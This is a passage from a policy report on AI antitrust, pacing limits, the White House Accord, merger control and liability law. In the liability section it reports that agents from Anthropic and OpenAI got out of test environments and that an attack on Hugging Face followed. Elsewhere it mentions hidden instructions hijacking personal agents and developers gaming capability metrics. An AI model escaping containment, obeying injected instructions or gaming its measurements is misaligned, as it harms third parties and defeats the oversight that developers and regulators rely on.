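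A joint slowdown could still be very profitable for the leaders. Each spends heavily on research partly to keep up with the others, so if they all cut back at once, each would save money without losing customers to the rest. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff and gives no weight to customers' losses, as a cartel's rule would. An agreement to slow down could therefore make people safer and the developers richer, so their support for it wouldn't show whether they cared more about safety or profit.

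Some opponents of an antitrust exemption want much stricter regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant one, because the companies could collude and stifle competition. Europe's top antitrust official has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The same article quotes a senior American enforcer who wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

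Most antitrust specialists seem to oppose an exemption but welcome official guidance. That was the most common answer in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, of experts it had selected, though the Chamber published no count of the answers. Several contributors recommended business reviews. One warned that industries have often written anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another doubted that regulators have the authority or expertise to weigh safety against competition.

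The evidence supports this middle position for talks about tests and incidents, because the law is already fairly permissive there and companies mainly need reassurance. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Guidance is less useful for a binding limit on development speed. A waiver would let willing developers agree to such a limit, but a statute would also bind those that refused, and public officials would set the limit.

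### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The plan resembles Alaga and Schuett's, except that a model's general ability, rather than a failed test for a particular danger, would trigger the restriction.

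OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a developer's model may reach.

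Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That training could make an agent much better at finding weaknesses in software without making it better at predicting text.

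A limit on training compute would have a similar gap. Kaplan reports that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would probably need to combine several measures, including tests for specific dangers.

A shared limit would carry much the same legal risk as a pause, because competitors would be agreeing on how good their products may be. Anthropic took much less risk by publishing its figures, which required no agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, earlier information about a rival's progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, so even an imperfect public measure of progress could help.

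### The White House Accord

The developers' main joint commitment so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, contains nothing about speed. President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September.

Gan describes four layers of protection that each company is supposed to set up. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of the company's models, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines the company, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, which may itself raise antitrust concerns.

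The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text suggests that governments might later turn the steps into law. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place before the standards are set.

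Gan argues that the accord leaves the race in place, because each lab still gains as much as before from arriving early. Extra safety work even encourages labs to speed up, since another month of delay prevents less danger once they know more about safety. If every lab doubles its safety share from 5% to 10% of computing power, racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 59%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 68%. Even a safety share of 25%, as in the earlier example, leaves the chance of catastrophe at 54%.

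Audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive. If productivity rose by a quarter, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. But the labs would respond by raising capability research to 61%, which would bring the chance up to 66% and cancel about a quarter of the improvement.

A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a great achievement for a set of audits. The fall would probably be larger if safety research had better returns than Gan assumes, since in the model, multiplying its share by five makes safety knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast. The model also doesn't measure how well monitoring or oversight works. An auditor who found a hidden flaw, or a board committee that stopped a dangerous release, could do more good than the figures imply. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find.

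The model leaves out foreign rivals, and its labs can't change speed in response to each other. Within those limits, Gan makes a convincing case that audits and speed limits serve different purposes. They could also support each other. A lab that secretly broke a speed limit would gain a lead, so someone would have to check compliance, and the accord's auditors would already be inside each company.

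### Changing who owns what

Governments can also act on market structure. Merger control lets them block a purchase or attach conditions to it. Separation of layers would bar a firm in one layer of the stack from owning a business in another. Access duties require the owner of a device, operating system or store of data to share it with competitors. The effects in the table are inferences from the economic models and from how the three strategies work.

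| Tool | Release pressure | Safety investment | Control over deployed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Could go either way, because the race models disagree about an extra rival | Protects independent firms that test or secure models | Keeps alternatives available when a supplier fails or a government stops it |
| Separation of layers | Probably rises for a model maker that loses income from other products | Adds independent customers, but lets each firm leave work to the other | Divides the powers to change, watch and stop an agent |
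| Access duties | Falls for newcomers that can reach users later, but may rise for the owner | Helps makers of outside safety tools, but gives the owner less to gain from screening | Gives users more choice and makes it harder for the owner to cut an agent off |

A merger between two leading labs could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the model. Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53% in Gan's main model but raises it from 39% to 42% in Polborn's example. A regulator therefore has no firm basis for approving such a merger on safety grounds, and the merger would still raise the usual concerns about prices and choice. In March, a White House adviser described "at least five frontier AI labs" as a blessing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

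Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, for $12.93 billion, in a merger that joins different layers of the AI industry. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is examining whether the deal could tie developers who use Hugging Face to Nvidia's chips and CUDA software. Nvidia has pledged to keep the site open to other companies' hardware. The pledge matters for safety as well as price, because Hugging Face could investigate the July break-in only by running an open-weight model that no supplier could restrict.

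European regulators may have trouble reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. A merger normally needs EU approval only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million of revenue in the EU, and Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year worldwide. Nvidia is paying about 86 times that, presumably for the site's influence over which models and chips developers use. The EU did review Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, a small company, and Bologa expects the EU's top court to rule in December on Nvidia's challenge to that review.

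Specialists disagree about how early regulators should act. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy* (Barnett, 2026) objects that regulators are investigating a young market before they can identify any significant harm to competition. Baer and Wheeler's *Too little, too late* argues in effect that waiting for harm before enforcing is too slow for technology markets. Ferguson's priorities are closer to the early approach on acquisitions, since he doesn't want companies to buy their way to a monopoly "somewhere in the supply chain", Broadband Breakfast reports. Mergers are much easier to stop than to undo, which favours reviewing them early even if regulators wait before regulating conduct.

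Bologa quotes Gail Slater, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division and worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products with lower prices or better access to computing power. Separation would remove the company's reason to do so by barring it from owning such products. But it would also divide safety work that one firm can now do alone. Separate firms would have to negotiate over who should fix a fault, and each might hope that the other would pay. Requiring the cloud company to treat all customers alike would disrupt safety work less, though it would be harder to enforce.

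### Whether access duties make agents less secure

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires the owners of the largest operating systems to let competitors use the same device features that the owners' services use. For a personal agent, those features might include the ability to read messages and operate other apps.

Device owners object that this is dangerous. Instructions hidden in a message can trick an agent with such permissions, and device owners can't inspect or repair a competitor's agent as easily as their own. A fault could expose people who never chose the agent, such as everyone who has written to its user.

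Opening a platform to other agents makes people less safe on average only if the newcomers' agents are worse than the platform owner's, or if a fault in one can spread to the others. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance each year of a serious fault. If every phone runs the same agent, there is a 1% chance that all users are affected. If 20 agents have equal shares and independent faults, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%, but each failure affects only a twentieth of users. The expected number of affected users is the same, and a failure on every phone at once becomes very unlikely.

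Newcomers' agents may well be worse, so the platform owner needs some power to refuse them. The Digital Markets Act sensibly permits protective measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Under that test, an owner could require outside agents to pass the same security tests as its own and to ask before sending money. It could also suspend an agent during an attack, if somebody independent reviewed the decision afterwards. It couldn't exclude every competitor out of a general fear of hidden instructions, because its own agent has the same weakness.

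Shared data raises a harder problem, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. Regulators can reduce the danger by limiting what competitors receive. Abbott recommends anonymised or aggregated data, independent administrators, and "clean rooms", where a firm can analyse data without taking it away. He proposes these measures to prevent collusion, but they would also protect the people whose data is shared.

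### Legal duties along the supply chain

A legislature can also set duties for each firm without changing the market's structure, as the EU's AI Act does. The Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Makers of general-purpose models must also give technical information to firms that build on those models, which should help reduce the gaps in disclosure between model makers and agent builders.

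For uses that the act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the firm that builds the system has further duties. The deployer must follow the builder's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee the system. A furniture shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. This division of duties makes it harder for a model maker to leave all the safety work to its customers, as it could if a weak rule bound only deployers.

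Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the duties on model makers raise safety practices across the industry in a coordinated way. They therefore act as a common rule on precautions without any agreement between competitors. They don't directly limit developers' speed, although a slow evaluation can delay a release.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion. Reuters reported in December that the Commission planned to investigate both Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had got out of test environments. Some lawyers think the act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the act would not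 apply to a prototype that its developer never sells, even if it is more dangerous than models the act does cover.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, addresses the same kind of harm in a different way. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was running its own models, so there was no separate deployer to share the blame. A judgment against the company would give every developer a financial reason to contain its internal tests, whichever commercial strategy it follows. But a court can act only after somebody has been harmed, and it may take years to decide.

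A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counts it among three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. In the earlier furniture shop example, a $100,000 safeguard would save strangers $400,000 a year, but nobody in the supply chain had a reason to buy it. A model maker that had to compensate the strangers would buy it if enough of them traced their losses and claimed. The act would also need to make careless deployers pay a share. Otherwise, a shop that gave its agent needless access to customers' addresses could leave its supplier to pay for the harm.

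The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would be a common legal requirement, so developers could obey it without making an agreement that the Sherman Act forbids. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire takeoff period in Gan's scenario of three racing labs.
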